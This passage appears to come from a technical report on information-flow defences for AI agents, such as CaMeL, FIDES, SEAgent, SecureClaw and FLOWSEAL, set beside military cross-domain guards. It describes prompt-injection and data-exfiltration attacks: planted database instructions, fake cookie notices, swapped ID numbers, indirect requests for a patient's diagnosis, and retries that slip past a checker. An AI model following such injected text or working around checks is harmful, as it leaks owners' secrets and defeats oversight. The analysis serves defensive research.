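With checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points using GPT-4o and 16 using o1. The paper reports a 6.3% loss from hiding data, but that figure is for o1 with the checks off. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points. A firm adopting FIDES would want the checks on, and would then complete fewer tasks than with an unprotected basic planner, by about 34 points with GPT-4o or 23 with o1.

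Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to this comparison in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Many real agents without such checks ask for a person's approval before any consequential action, so their completion rates include a lot of human help. The researchers, several of whom had built FIDES, instead counted the tasks an agent completed without asking anyone. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the labels and policies and has to justify opening a hidden variable.

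| Model | Basic planner with label checks, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals | Prudentia, no approvals | Basic planner, unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 72.3% |

Better models improved FIDES only a little, while telling the planner the rules helped much more. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approvals as the basic planner did with unlimited approvals. The extra planning raised the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o from 0.4 US cents for the basic planner with label checks to 1.5 for FIDES and 3.9 for Prudentia. These sums are small, and the developers had not tried to reduce them.

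Agents complete fewer tasks under stricter rules. Girrens and Wang's label checks, which also cover the arguments of tool calls, cut completion of single AgentDojo requests from 53% to 29%, a drop similar to the one on sequences of requests.

### When the next step depends on hidden text

A planner can forward three emails without knowing what they contain, and it can have the quarantined model summarise them. But if the user asks it to carry out today's to-do list, it has to read the list before it can choose a tool. The FIDES researchers call such tasks data dependent. They make up 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but only 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its general office tasks. In many of the banking failures, the planner had to follow instructions in a file, and once it had read the file, the policy no longer let it make payments.

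Typed answers help if someone can list the possible next steps in advance. For example, the planner can check whether an email contains a meeting request by reading a yes-or-no answer, then have the quarantined model fill in a calendar entry. This doesn't work for an open-ended to-do list, so Prudentia can prompt the user to vouch for the hidden text before the planner reads it. A trusted list of ten errands then needs one approval instead of ten.

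Even when an agent has a fixed list of steps, an attacker may be able to influence which ones it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) examines this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One attack used a fake cookie notice on a web page, and an added check struggled to distinguish fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary work. The defenses also gave the models more text to process. The version built on CaMeL added 1.88 times the amount an undefended agent used, and the version built on FIDES added 29.6 times that amount because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

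### Protected agents that talk to each other

Splitting work among agents brings back the channels that Rushby worried about. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The summary contained an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

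Each agent had followed its rules, but untrusted data had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this flaw if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner refers to the data only by name.

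They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 needed no protection here, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to larger tests in which adaptive attackers beat every leading model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. All of these runs used CaMeL without data policies,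 so they measure protection against hijacking but not the benefits or drawbacks of secrecy checks.

For the manufacturing firm, multi-CaMeL would let the board agent pass the delivery date to the supplier agent as a hidden value that keeps its label. The supplier agent could place it in a reply, but a secrecy policy would still have to allow the reply to be sent.

### Typed wrappers for classified data

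CaMeL and FIDES check labels while the agent's plan is running. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that rejects unsafe programs before they start. The agent writes programs in Scala and receives secret data inside a wrapper of type "Classified". A program may apply a function to the wrapped data, but the compiler accepts only pure functions, which can't write files, use the network or affect anything else outside themselves. The result stays in a wrapper, and opening the wrapper requires a permission that the agent doesn't have and can't create.

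In one example, an agent compares confidential contracts. It writes a program that fetches the wrapped documents, finds the differences, has a separate model without tools summarise them, and saves the summary to an approved file. The agent's own model never sees the contracts. A program that sent a contract over the network from inside the wrapper would not compile.

TACIT can therefore treat the agent's model as a possible attacker. Its security still depends on the compiler, the library, the system that runs the programs, and any local model that reads the secrets. The compiler can't check whether that local model retains information from one document when it summarises the next, so the people who run the model have to ensure that it doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that TACIT resisted the attack in all but one of 1,926 AgentDojo runs. In the exception, the agent only quoted a hotel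 review that contained the attacker's text.

With TACIT, the office assistant could prepare a wrapped reply containing the delivery date, but the manager would have to open and send it. Someone also has to define a typed environment for each kind of agent, with the data and tools it may use.

### Secrets in the model's weights

All of these designs can use one model in several domains because only training changes its weights. A model trained on board papers may later reproduce parts of them in an unrelated conversation, and clearing the context won't prevent this. Under the cautious rule from the previous section, the weights take the combined label of all the training data, and so does everything the model writes. If the firm trained its assistant on board papers, the assistant could not send the supplier any message, even one unrelated to those papers.

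The rules do allow weights to move upward. A model trained only on public data can be copied into every domain, where it can read local secrets in its context. A domain that needs special training can train its own copy and keep it there. The military scheme with 21 labels might then need 21 models, each trained and tested separately. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If training data counts as input, models trained on data from different levels have to stay separate.

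A model's weights also have an integrity label. Developers train general-purpose models largely on text written by strangers, so Biba's strict rules would give almost all of them the lowest integrity and bar them from altering reliable records. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by assuming that the planner's model is trustworthy. Hiding the supplier's email from the planner therefore does not protect against an instruction planted in the model's training data.

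## How a guard moves data between domains

Separate domains still have to exchange some data. The supplier agent can't answer the supplier until a person or program gives it the delivery date from the board's domain. Military designers faced this problem in the 1970s, and the ACCAT Guard was one of their early solutions.

### The ACCAT Guard

The Guard connected two ordinary databases that ran at different security levels. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) describes how it handled a query. Someone using the less secret database sent the query, and the Guard passed it to the more secret one. An operator or a program then removed secrets from the reply, and the Guard displayed the result to a human Security Watch Officer, who decided how secret it still was. If the new classification was low enough for the less secret system, the Guard sent the reply. Otherwise,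 the reply went back to have more removed.

Rushby reports that messages going up passed freely, while the officer had to approve each message going down. But the KSOS kernel under the Guard forbade sending data down, so the Guard needed trusted processes that were exempt from this rule, and verifying them took far more resources than planned. Rushby found it unclear how the kernel had made the Guard more secure or easier to verify. That seems a little harsh, because the kernel did stop other programs from sending data down, but all the difficult code was in the exempt processes, where the kernel didn't help.

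Letting all data pass unchecked from the low side to the high side made sense when the main worry was leaks and the high side was a database that answered queries. Doing so would be a mistake with an agent on the high side, because a query could contain injected instructions.

### Inside a transfer guard

Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, compares modern guards with firewalls. A firewall joins networks of the same security level and blocks unwanted connections, while a guard joins networks of different levels and forwards no packets between them. The guard lets through only a few services, such as email and file transfer, and filters their content for secrets and malicious material.

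Suppose the manufacturing firm put a guard between its board network and its supplier network, and a manager sent a delivery notice with a drawing attached. A typical guard would work through these steps:

1. It ends the incoming connection. The guard receives the whole message as if it were the final recipient, and throws the network packets away. This removes anything hidden in the packet headers and stops attacks that rely on malformed packets reaching the other side. It has no effect on the message itself.
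2. It parses the message, which means identifying each type of data and splitting the message into parts, including any files inside the attachment. This catches a program disguised as a drawing. An encrypted file would defeat the later filters, so NIST requires systems to keep encrypted data from bypassing them, and treats any encoding that the filters don't recognise in the same way. The parser is itself a weak point, because it reads hostile input and a bug in it could give an attacker control of the guard.
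3. It checks the format against a schema, which is a list of permitted fields and values. A delivery notice might need a known order number, a date and a whole number of parts. The check catches extra fields and impossible values, but it passes a false or secret value that has the right form.
4. It searches for forbidden words. This "dirty-word" filter catches careless mistakes, such as a project's code name left in a paragraph. It misses paraphrases, misspellings and words inside pictures, and it blocks harmless text that happens to contain a listed word.
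5. It strips or rebuilds the file. The guard may delete comments, earlier drafts and embedded programs, or convert a Word document to plain text. This removes material that the sender can't see and may have forgotten. Secrets in the visible text survive.
6. It relabels the result for its destination. This step catches nothing, and if an earlier filter made a mistake, the new label makes the mistake look official.
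7. It sends the result over a new connection. If the guard works properly, only the output of the last filter can leave, but the guard can't recall a message once it has gone.
8. It logs what each filter did. The log helps staff to investigate a leak afterwards, though it may itself contain the secrets that the filters removed.

NIST lists many of these steps as separate controls in its catalogue for government systems. The catalogue also includes redundant filters, such as two image filters built on different vendors' code, so that one bug doesn't let a bad file through. NIST notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack such features.

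Designers could automate guards for fixed-format messages long before they could do so for free text, because a schema can specify in advance nearly everything a fixed-format message may contain. If the firm has ten open orders, allows any date in the next year and never orders more than 1,000 parts, there are 3.65 million possible delivery notices, so each notice carries at most about 22 bits (log₂ 3,650,000). Someone can decide once which orders, dates and quantities may go out, and a short program can apply that decision to every notice.

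There is no such list for free text. A message of 200 lower-case letters and spaces can carry about 950 bits, and its meaning depends on what the reader already knows. "We are considering other options for next year" contains no suspicious word, but it would reveal the board's plan to the supplier. A filter would have to understand the sentence to stop it, so guards continued to rely on human reviewers for free text.

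### Forcing data through every filter

The filters are useless if a message can skip them. Many guards ran on operating systems that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, but Brindle (2008), in *Security Anti-Pattern*, explains why those rules are poor at preventing this. For example, the builders of a guard that moves files from a low network to a high one might run the receiving program at Unclassified, the virus filter at Secret and the sending program at Top Secret. The rules then allow data to flow upwards through all three programs, but they also allow the receiving program to write directly to the sending program, skipping the virus filter.

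Builders addressed this gap by adding categories. That doesn't help a guard that moves data to a lower level, because its programs have to be exempt from the rules. Levels are also meaningless when neither side ranks above the other, as with two allies' networks or two clients' files that a company keeps apart.

W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain proposed a better method in a 1985 paper about Honeywell's Secure Ada Target computer, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. They wanted an assured pipeline, meaning a program that data must pass through on its way from one place to another. Their example was a labeller, which prints the correct classification at the top and bottom of each page. To prove that such a pipeline is secure, an analyst has to show three things:

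- No data can bypass the labeller.
- Nothing can remove or change the labels afterwards.
- The labeller chooses the right labels.

Biba's integrity levels don't solve the problem of protecting page labels until printing. If labelled and unlabelled pages have the same integrity level, the system can't distinguish them, and a hostile program could alter a label before the page is printed. The same attack is possible if labelled pages have a lower level. If they have a higher level, data has to move up in integrity along the pipeline, so every program in it needs an exemption from Biba's rules.

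Boebert and Kain instead used type enforcement. The system assigns every program to a class and every piece of data to a type, then looks up each access in a table. (They called the classes "domains", a different use of the word from a security domain.) A second table controls which programs may start which others. For the labeller, the two tables come to this:

| Program class | Unlabelled pages | Labelled pages | Other class it may start |
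|---|---|---|---|
| User programs | read, write | no access | labeller |
| Labeller | read | read, write | output program |
| Output program | no access | read | none |

A hostile user program can't forge a labelled page or start the output program directly, and the output program can't read an unlabelled page. Every page therefore has to go through the labeller, and no program in the chain needs an exemption.

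This makes the proof much simpler. Once analysts verify that the hardware enforces the tables, they can establish from the tables alone that only the labeller writes labelled pages and that the output program reads only those pages. They still have to prove that the labeller looks up the right label and finds the top and bottom of each page, and check that the output program does not change the labels. Output programs are complicated and differ between devices, so Boebert and Kain expected to do this last check informally. Even a well-designed pipeline can therefore end in a program that has not been fully proved correct.

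### The logging process as a way round the filters

SELinux also uses type enforcement, and Brindle recommends it for guards. It helps with a flaw in the obvious design for logging and monitoring. A guard's filters have to report what they do, and staff need to monitor them and shut them down in an emergency. In the obvious design, one large program does all this by exchanging data with every filter, and it sends its logs to the high side.

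The logging program is a second path through the guard. Suppose a file from the low network has passed only the first of four filters. If an attacker can get the file's contents into a log entry, the logging program will carry them to the high side without the other three checks. The program is large, it receives data that the filters haven't finished checking, and its designers wrote it to keep records, not to resist attack. These properties weaken the usual defence of the design, which is that the logging program belongs to the trusted computing base.

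Brindle's remedy is to split the logging program into small parts, one for each filter, and to send the log entries through the same pipeline as the data. A type enforcement table can allow these connections and block all others, so no single program has to be trusted with a way to bypass the filters. The table guarantees only that data passes through every filter, not that each filter is effective.

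### The guard's place in an agent

A guard fits naturally between an agent's model and its tools, because the model can affect the outside world only through tool calls. The guard can inspect the arguments of each call, such as the address, subject and body of an email, before the call runs.

The guard has to run where the agent can't change it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, four popular self-hosted agents. All four, including two whose developers had made security a main aim, enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may therefore be able to switch off the permission checks as well.

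Typed arguments correspond to the military's fixed-format messages. The manufacturing firm could give its assistant a tool that takes only an order number and a date, and then build an assured pipeline around it:

| Program | Board memo | Proposed date | Approved reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the memo | read | write | no access |
| Date checker | no access | read | write |
| Mail program | no access | no access | read |

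The date checker accepts a date within the next year and inserts it into a fixed sentence. Even if an attacker controls the model, only that sentence, with a valid date, can reach the mail program. The firm must still decide beforehand that delivery dates may go to suppliers.

Agents also have their own versions of the logging process. Developers keep traces, which are records of everything the model read and did. According to Pirch and colleagues, how much of this record a user sees depends partly on the communication channel and on a setting for the level of detail. If the firm sends its traces to an outside monitoring company, the board memo goes with them and bypasses the date checker. Shared memory, messages between agents, and error reports that quote the data that caused the error can also carry secrets past the guard.

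Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, found a gap in IsolateGPT, an agent system that gives each tool a separate model and has a central model plan the work. IsolateGPT blocked nearly all attacks that arrived in tool results. But its isolation didn't cover documents the central model retrieved from a database, and when the researchers planted instructions in those documents, 43–55% of attacks succeeded. Some attacks also got through a helper model that handled intermediate steps, because the system didn't check the helper's permissions properly.

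### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues presented a guard they built, SEAgent, in January 2026. During each task, it keeps a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against rules in a format based on SELinux's, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The rules depend mainly on each tool's label, which records what kind of thing the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how much harm it could do. The label also records whether the tool's results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write if information from an unfiltered outside source could have reached it by any path, including through another agent.

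SEAgent treats memory more carefully than IsolateGPT. After each request, it clears both the agent's context and the graph. If a later request needs something from an earlier one, a model selects the stored entries, and SEAgent restores the links that show where they came from. Clearing only the graph would be dangerous because an instruction from a web page could stay in the context and appear to have no outside source.

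On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and 0% against SEAgent. The rule checks averaged 3 to 6 milliseconds in two multi-agent tests, so speed isn't an obstacle.

The rules are blunt, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The supplier's email is an unfiltered outside source, so if the firm labels sending mail as moderately sensitive, SEAgent will stop the office assistant from answering any supplier, whatever the reply contains. Ji and colleagues measured attacks on one pair of benchmarks and usefulness on another, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how much ordinary work these rules would block.

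On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks without attacks, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia. The researchers suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, but then anyone who can edit an article could feed the agent text that the rules treat as safe. In a second version of the test, which used the memory system, the average score fell only from 73% to 68%, but the score on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74% to 50%.

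SEAgent also differs from type enforcement in allowing a call when no rule applies. In Boebert and Kain's tables, a missing entry means no access. SEAgent's default causes fewer interruptions, but a firm that forgets to write a rule for a new tool gets no protection and no warning.

### SecureClaw

SecureClaw, the system by Ma and Schmid that did best in the earlier benchmark comparison, is closer to a traditional guard. Its agent runs in an untrusted part of the system, and only a separate program called the executor can directly access the services that send mail or make payments.

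When the agent proposes an action, a trusted gateway adds the user's identity and the session, then writes the whole request in a fixed form, r. It computes a short code

h = HMAC(k, r),

where HMAC is a standard cryptographic function and k is a secret key that the agent doesn't have. A policy engine approves or refuses that exact request, and its decision is tied to h. The executor computes the code again from the request it has received, and acts only if the two codes match and nobody has used the approval before. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the code changes and the executor refuses.

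This design meets the first two of Boebert and Kain's conditions for actions, provided the agent has no other path to the outside services. The agent can't bypass the check or alter a request after it. Ma and Schmid tried 25 attacks on this mechanism, including forged and reused approvals, and the executor blocked them all. It also accepted four legitimate requests. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds, compared with 500 to 2,000 for a typical model response.

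Checking actions alone would not stop secrets from spreading inside the system. SecureClaw therefore stores protected data outside the agent and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. Ma and Schmid tested the executor's check and the reference numbers separately on 24 attacked cases from AgentLeak. With only the executor's check, secrets leaked between agents in five cases and into shared memory in two. With only the reference numbers, neither kind of leak occurred. The sample is small, but the results fit the earlier benchmark result for Faramesh, which checks only actions and didn't reduce leaks.

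When SecureClaw refuses an action, the agent receives one of a fixed set of responses with a general reason and a suggestion, such as saving a draft for approval. The response contains no protected data, so it can't be used to get around the guard. In a sample of 50 attacked tasks, these suggestions raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%, and still no attacks succeeded.

The summary is the weakest part. Fixed rules produce it without a language model. They replace items such as email addresses and account numbers with tokens, keep up to eight fields or items from each group, and cut each text field to 512 characters. If the board's plan to replace the supplier appears early in the memo, it could fit within that limit. The agent would then have the secret in its context, and the reference number would protect only the rest of the memo.

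### Where free text defeats the schema

In all four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw on AgentDojo, the executor correctly carried out an action the policy allowed. In three, the action went to a person the attacker had chosen, and in the fourth it changed the wrong item. Of the 16 AgentLeak cases that still leaked, 15 leaked the data in the agent's final answer.

A value can have the right type and still come from an attacker. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading outside data, in a smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give a daughter access to the front door, using the identification number in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message giving a different number, and CaMeL, following its plan, gave the attacker access. A schema would have accepted the attacker's number because it was valid. A check against the owner's list of family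 members would have caught the substitution, but an agent with that list would hardly have needed the message.

The problem is worse when an argument can be any text. The schema for an email requires a body, and a harmless reply and the full board memo both satisfy it. Because attackers can influence arguments, SEAgent mostly avoids rules about them. It does allow rules that search an argument for a pattern, but such patterns are easy to get wrong. One example in the paper is meant to check that a web address belongs to a particular site. It accepts any address that contains the site's name, so an attacker could put that name at the end of an address on another server.

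Commands are even harder to check. Many agents have a tool that runs whatever text the model writes as a command on the computer. The schema defines this text as a single argument, but it may contain an entire program that reads files and contacts outside servers. A guard that approves the call without limiting what the program can do has in effect approved every other tool as well.

The best remedy is to replace general tools with narrow ones, such as one that sends only a delivery date. Each narrow tool needs its own schema, filters and release rule. Adam estimates that a new military guard takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, and therefore recommends buying an existing one and changing its rules where possible. A firm could write a date checker in an afternoon, but it would need many such tools to cover everything its assistant does.

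Boebert and Kain could read their guarantees from a table because the table stayed the same until someone installed a new version of the system. Agents of the kind that Pirch and colleagues studied are becoming less fixed. Their users can add skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task, from marketplaces with over a million entries. A skill may include its own programs, and the model decides during the task which tools to use. If an agent can add a new tool while it works, the firm has to block that tool until someone has added it to the table.

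## Who decides what may be released

A guard can force every message through its filters, but something must determine what the filters pass. This can be a rule, a person or a second model, and an attacker may try to influence any of them.

### Four questions about a release

Many programs have to release part of a secret. A login program reveals whether a guessed password is right, and a statistics program may publish the average of confidential salaries. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

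A policy can limit what is released without specifying who chooses it. Suppose a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can pick the digits asks for a different four each time and has all sixteen after four purchases.

| Question | What a policy can specify | For the reply to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What | which part of a secret, or how much of it | the delivery date of one order |
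| Who | the data's owner, or someone the owner appoints | the manager |
| Where | the one program that every release must go through | the date checker |
| When | after some event, or not before some time | once the firm has confirmed the order |

Intransitive noninterference, the property that forces every release through a declassifier, answers only the question of where. The question of what also has a precise form. Let m and n be two versions of the board memo. A policy of releasing only the date requires that

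reply(m) = reply(n) whenever date(m) = date(n).

Suppose memo m contains the plan to replace the supplier, memo n doesn't, and both give the date 3 March. The supplier must receive the same reply from either memo. This rules out a model that hints at the plan by choosing an odd day or writing more curtly. But the condition compares two runs, and a guard inspects only one, so no check on a single reply can show that the condition holds. Ordinary code that copies the date from a fixed field meets the condition by construction. If a model finds the date, the firm can at least test the model by changing the rest of the memo many times and looking for changes in the reply.

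### Releases that an attacker can steer

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, address the question of who. A system has robust declassification if attackers can affect neither what information it releases nor whether it releases any. They illustrate this with a one-line program, in which z is secret and y is public:

if x then y := declassify(z)

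An attacker who can set x decides whether the program releases z. An attacker who can copy another secret into z can make the program release that secret instead. If the attacker can do neither, the declassification is robust, although the program still releases information. Someone who interferes with a robust system learns no more than someone who only watches it, so an analyst can ignore attacks and examine what the system releases in ordinary use.

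Lecture notes from the University of Oregon apply this to the login program. An attacker who can overwrite the stored password with another secret can use the login screen to test guesses about that secret. The program still does what its designer intended, comparing each guess with whatever is in the password file.

Prompt injection breaks the same condition. In the office assistant, x corresponds to the planner's decision to reply and z to the reply's text. The supplier's email is part of the context that produces both. An instruction in the email to attach board papers changes z, and an instruction to write to a new address can cause a release that nobody at the firm wanted.

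A monitor can restore the condition with a rule like the email policy in FIDES, which lets an agent send private data to an outsider only if the agent's context has high integrity at the time of the call. But an assistant with a single context would fail this rule as soon as it read the supplier's email, which it has to do to learn what the supplier wants.

Myers and colleagues accept that strict robustness is too restrictive for many useful systems, so they propose a weaker property, qualified robustness. It lets untrusted data affect a release through values that the program has explicitly endorsed. The firm could endorse only the order number from the email. The definition assumes that an endorsed item may take any value, so the assistant's reply must be acceptable to the firm for every order number an attacker could write. If the sender gives a competitor's order number, an assistant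 that doesn't check whose order it is would reveal the competitor's delivery date. Code should first check that the order belongs to the sender.

Robustness also doesn't make a release wise, since the FIDES policy would still let the planner send the whole memo.

### Rules for fields and people for prose

*APPA* lets the monitor refer a call that fails its label check to "authorities", which may be fixed rules, human reviewers or a second model. Each authority has a written mandate that limits what it may approve, and several can be required to agree. An approval covers one call in its exact final form and then lapses, so the assistant can't use permission for one reply to send something else later.

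Military and government organisations use rules to decide whether formatted data may be released. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires agencies that export highly formatted text through a gateway to check its protective markings and the type and range of each value, and to audit the logs at least monthly. For other text, the manual calls for extra automated checks and has a trusted human decide when those checks can't determine the classification. The manual's reasons are that free text can contain hidden data and that its combined content may be more secret than its parts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises organisations to quarantine exports that fail a check until someone reviews them.

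Engineers who build guards call the human step reliable human review. Under the US Defense Department's version, in STIG Viewer's *Application Layer Gateway Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the guard must show the reviewer the data as the program that created it would display it, and wait for the reviewer's answer before acting. It must not let the reviewer skip any other filter, so a person who approves a drawing can't exempt it from the virus scan. One military guard, ISSE, can also require two reviewers, according to CSIAC, a US defence information centre. A sentence that misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other, so their mistakes aren't independent. If they were, and each reviewer missed one secret in 20, both would miss only one in 400.

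These requirements suit agents well. A manager should see the full text, the real address and every attachment before approving a reply. A box that reads "Send delivery date to supplier?" shows only the agent's description of the message, which an injected instruction may have shaped.

The display requirement also has a gap. A spreadsheet program doesn't display hidden rows, so a reviewer who looks at a spreadsheet in its ordinary form won't see them, and data has leaked this way. After a run of accidental breaches in summer 2023, British officials looked for common causes. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review* (2025), which the government did not publish for almost two years, found weak controls on exporting large collections of sensitive data. Local Government Lawyer's *Government releases previously undisclosed review into public sector data breaches* reports that the other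 two themes were emails that revealed people's details to the wrong recipients and personal data hidden in spreadsheets. In one breach, an email chain exposed the addresses of 245 applicants to a relocation programme for Afghans.

Redaction can fail in a similar way. A black box drawn over a name in a PDF may leave the name in the file, where any reader can copy it. The British Government Security Guidance's *How to Publish Information Safely* warns of redaction mistakes and extra data stored in emails and images. It recommends exporting tables to a simple format such as CSV, a plain list of values, which can make hidden data visible. For an agent, code should do this export before the reviewer sees the file, because the reviewer can't judge data that isn't shown on screen.

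The other weakness is inattention. Both *APPA* and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warn that frequent approval requests tire users, who then confirm without reading, and the second paper adds that attackers can exploit this by deceiving the user. Neither paper measures the effect, so there is less evidence of it among users of agents than its frequent mention suggests. The worry is still reasonable, because reviewing was a Security Watch Officer's job on the ACCAT Guard, whereas a manager who approves 50 messages a day has other work and wants each message to go out.

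### A checker with a one-word answer

If rules don't work on prose and people can't read all of it, a model is the obvious candidate to decide what may be released. Many developers instruct the agent's own model to be careful. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly and presents an alternative, FLOWSEAL.

Their running example is an agent that works for Jane and has access to the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark. Mark's former wife, Emily, wants it. One existing defence instructs the agent to check the identity of anyone who requests information, ask Mark for consent and wait for his reply. It works against direct requests. The researchers devised three attacks in which nobody appears to request information:

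- Emily shares a half-finished page and invites the agent to fill in its part.
- Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing secret, but whatever it leaves on the page is true.
- Emily asks by email for the one-word reply "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

FLOWSEAL makes the release decision outside the conversation. Someone first registers the protected records and their owners. Ordinary code then intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It lets messages to approved recipients through, blocks known bad ones, and sends everything else to a separate model. That model sees only the protected records and the proposed text, not Emily's messages or the agent's reasoning, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED.

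The researchers ran each attack on 105 scenarios, three times each. The first three rows give the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| | Agent told to check identity and consent | Separate model filtering the agent's output | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting errors | 75.6% | 54.2% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 44.7% | 25.1% | 72.4% |

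FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across these and five other sets of attacks. Much of this protection comes from the checker. When the researchers replaced it with one that passed everything, 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-page attack. When the replacement blocked everything, the agent completed no ordinary tasks, because the owners in this test ignored all requests for consent.

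The agent's caution still matters. Shim and colleagues describe their instructions to the agent as helpful but not critical for security, but when they removed the instructions and kept the checker, the leak rate in the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 8.8%. The checker alone is therefore a weaker barrier than one would infer from the headline figures.

The threat model is also narrower than the one an office assistant faces. The recipient is hostile, but the tools work correctly and nobody uses prompt injection. Shim and colleagues leave injection to other defences and point to recent progress in training models to resist it. An office assistant that reads strangers' mail would need one of those defences as well.

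A more basic limit is that FLOWSEAL's checker establishes only where a text came from, and the owner of the record still decides whether to release it. The checker is instructed to block any text that derives from a protected record. The delivery date comes from the board memo, so the correct output for the reply to the supplier is BLOCKED. The owner's consent applies to whole records. If the firm registered the memo as one record, permission to share it with the supplier would cover the plan as well as the date. *APPA*'s approvals fit this case better because each covers one exact message.

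Consent also worked poorly in the tests. In a version where the owner always agreed when asked, the agent often did not ask, and FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the information it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences.

### Whether one model can check another

One objection to FLOWSEAL is that the checking model may share the agent's faults. Both may have learned from similar text, so an argument that persuades the agent may also persuade the checker. If both missed the same messages, the second check would add nothing.

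The usual reply is that a checker with a narrow input and a one-word output gives an attacker less to exploit. FLOWSEAL's results support this, because the defences that failed also used models as judges. The output filter in the table judged each outgoing message without comparing it with the protected records. Another defence, PrivacyChecker, gave its judge the agent's recent activity, including text from the attacker's page. In a small test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the judge adopted the page's description of the exchange as "treatment coordination" and approved it. The deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items past PrivacyChecker and none past FLOWSEAL. The checker's input therefore seems to matter more than whether the checker is a model.

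The reply has limits, however, because an attacker who can influence the proposed text can still reach the checker. Emily could ask the agent to include a paragraph addressed to "the reviewer" that explains why the message is safe. The tests excluded prompt injection, so they don't show how the checker would respond. The checker's known weakness is that it sometimes misses paraphrased secrets. In the live test, the researchers would not have counted a paraphrase as a leak, because they counted only secrets that appeared word for word.

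Shared faults may also affect the measurements. In the main tests, a language model judged whether each secret had leaked. With other judges, FLOWSEAL's measured leak rate rose only from 0.5% to 0.8% or 1.0%, but those judges were also language models and could have missed some of the same paraphrases.

Retries also make leaks more likely. When the checker blocks a message, the agent rewrites it and tries again, so even an honest agent trying to help ends up searching for a wording that passes. If the checker missed 5% of leaking messages and each rewrite were an independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts would get through about 40% of the time. The firm could prevent this by sending a message to a person after the checker has blocked it once or twice.

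A refusal also carries information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected file, learns from the refusal that the file exists, and reports this in an innocent-looking email. FLOWSEAL's checker gives no reasons for refusing, which limits what each refusal reveals.

### Machine review at the State Department

The best evidence on machine release decisions at scale comes from the US State Department. American law opens permanent classified records to the public after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep them secret. The department has to review over 100,000 diplomatic cables a year, and expects more than 650,000 by 2030. The head of the review programme describes in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) how the department trained software on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The software classifies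 text but does not generate it.

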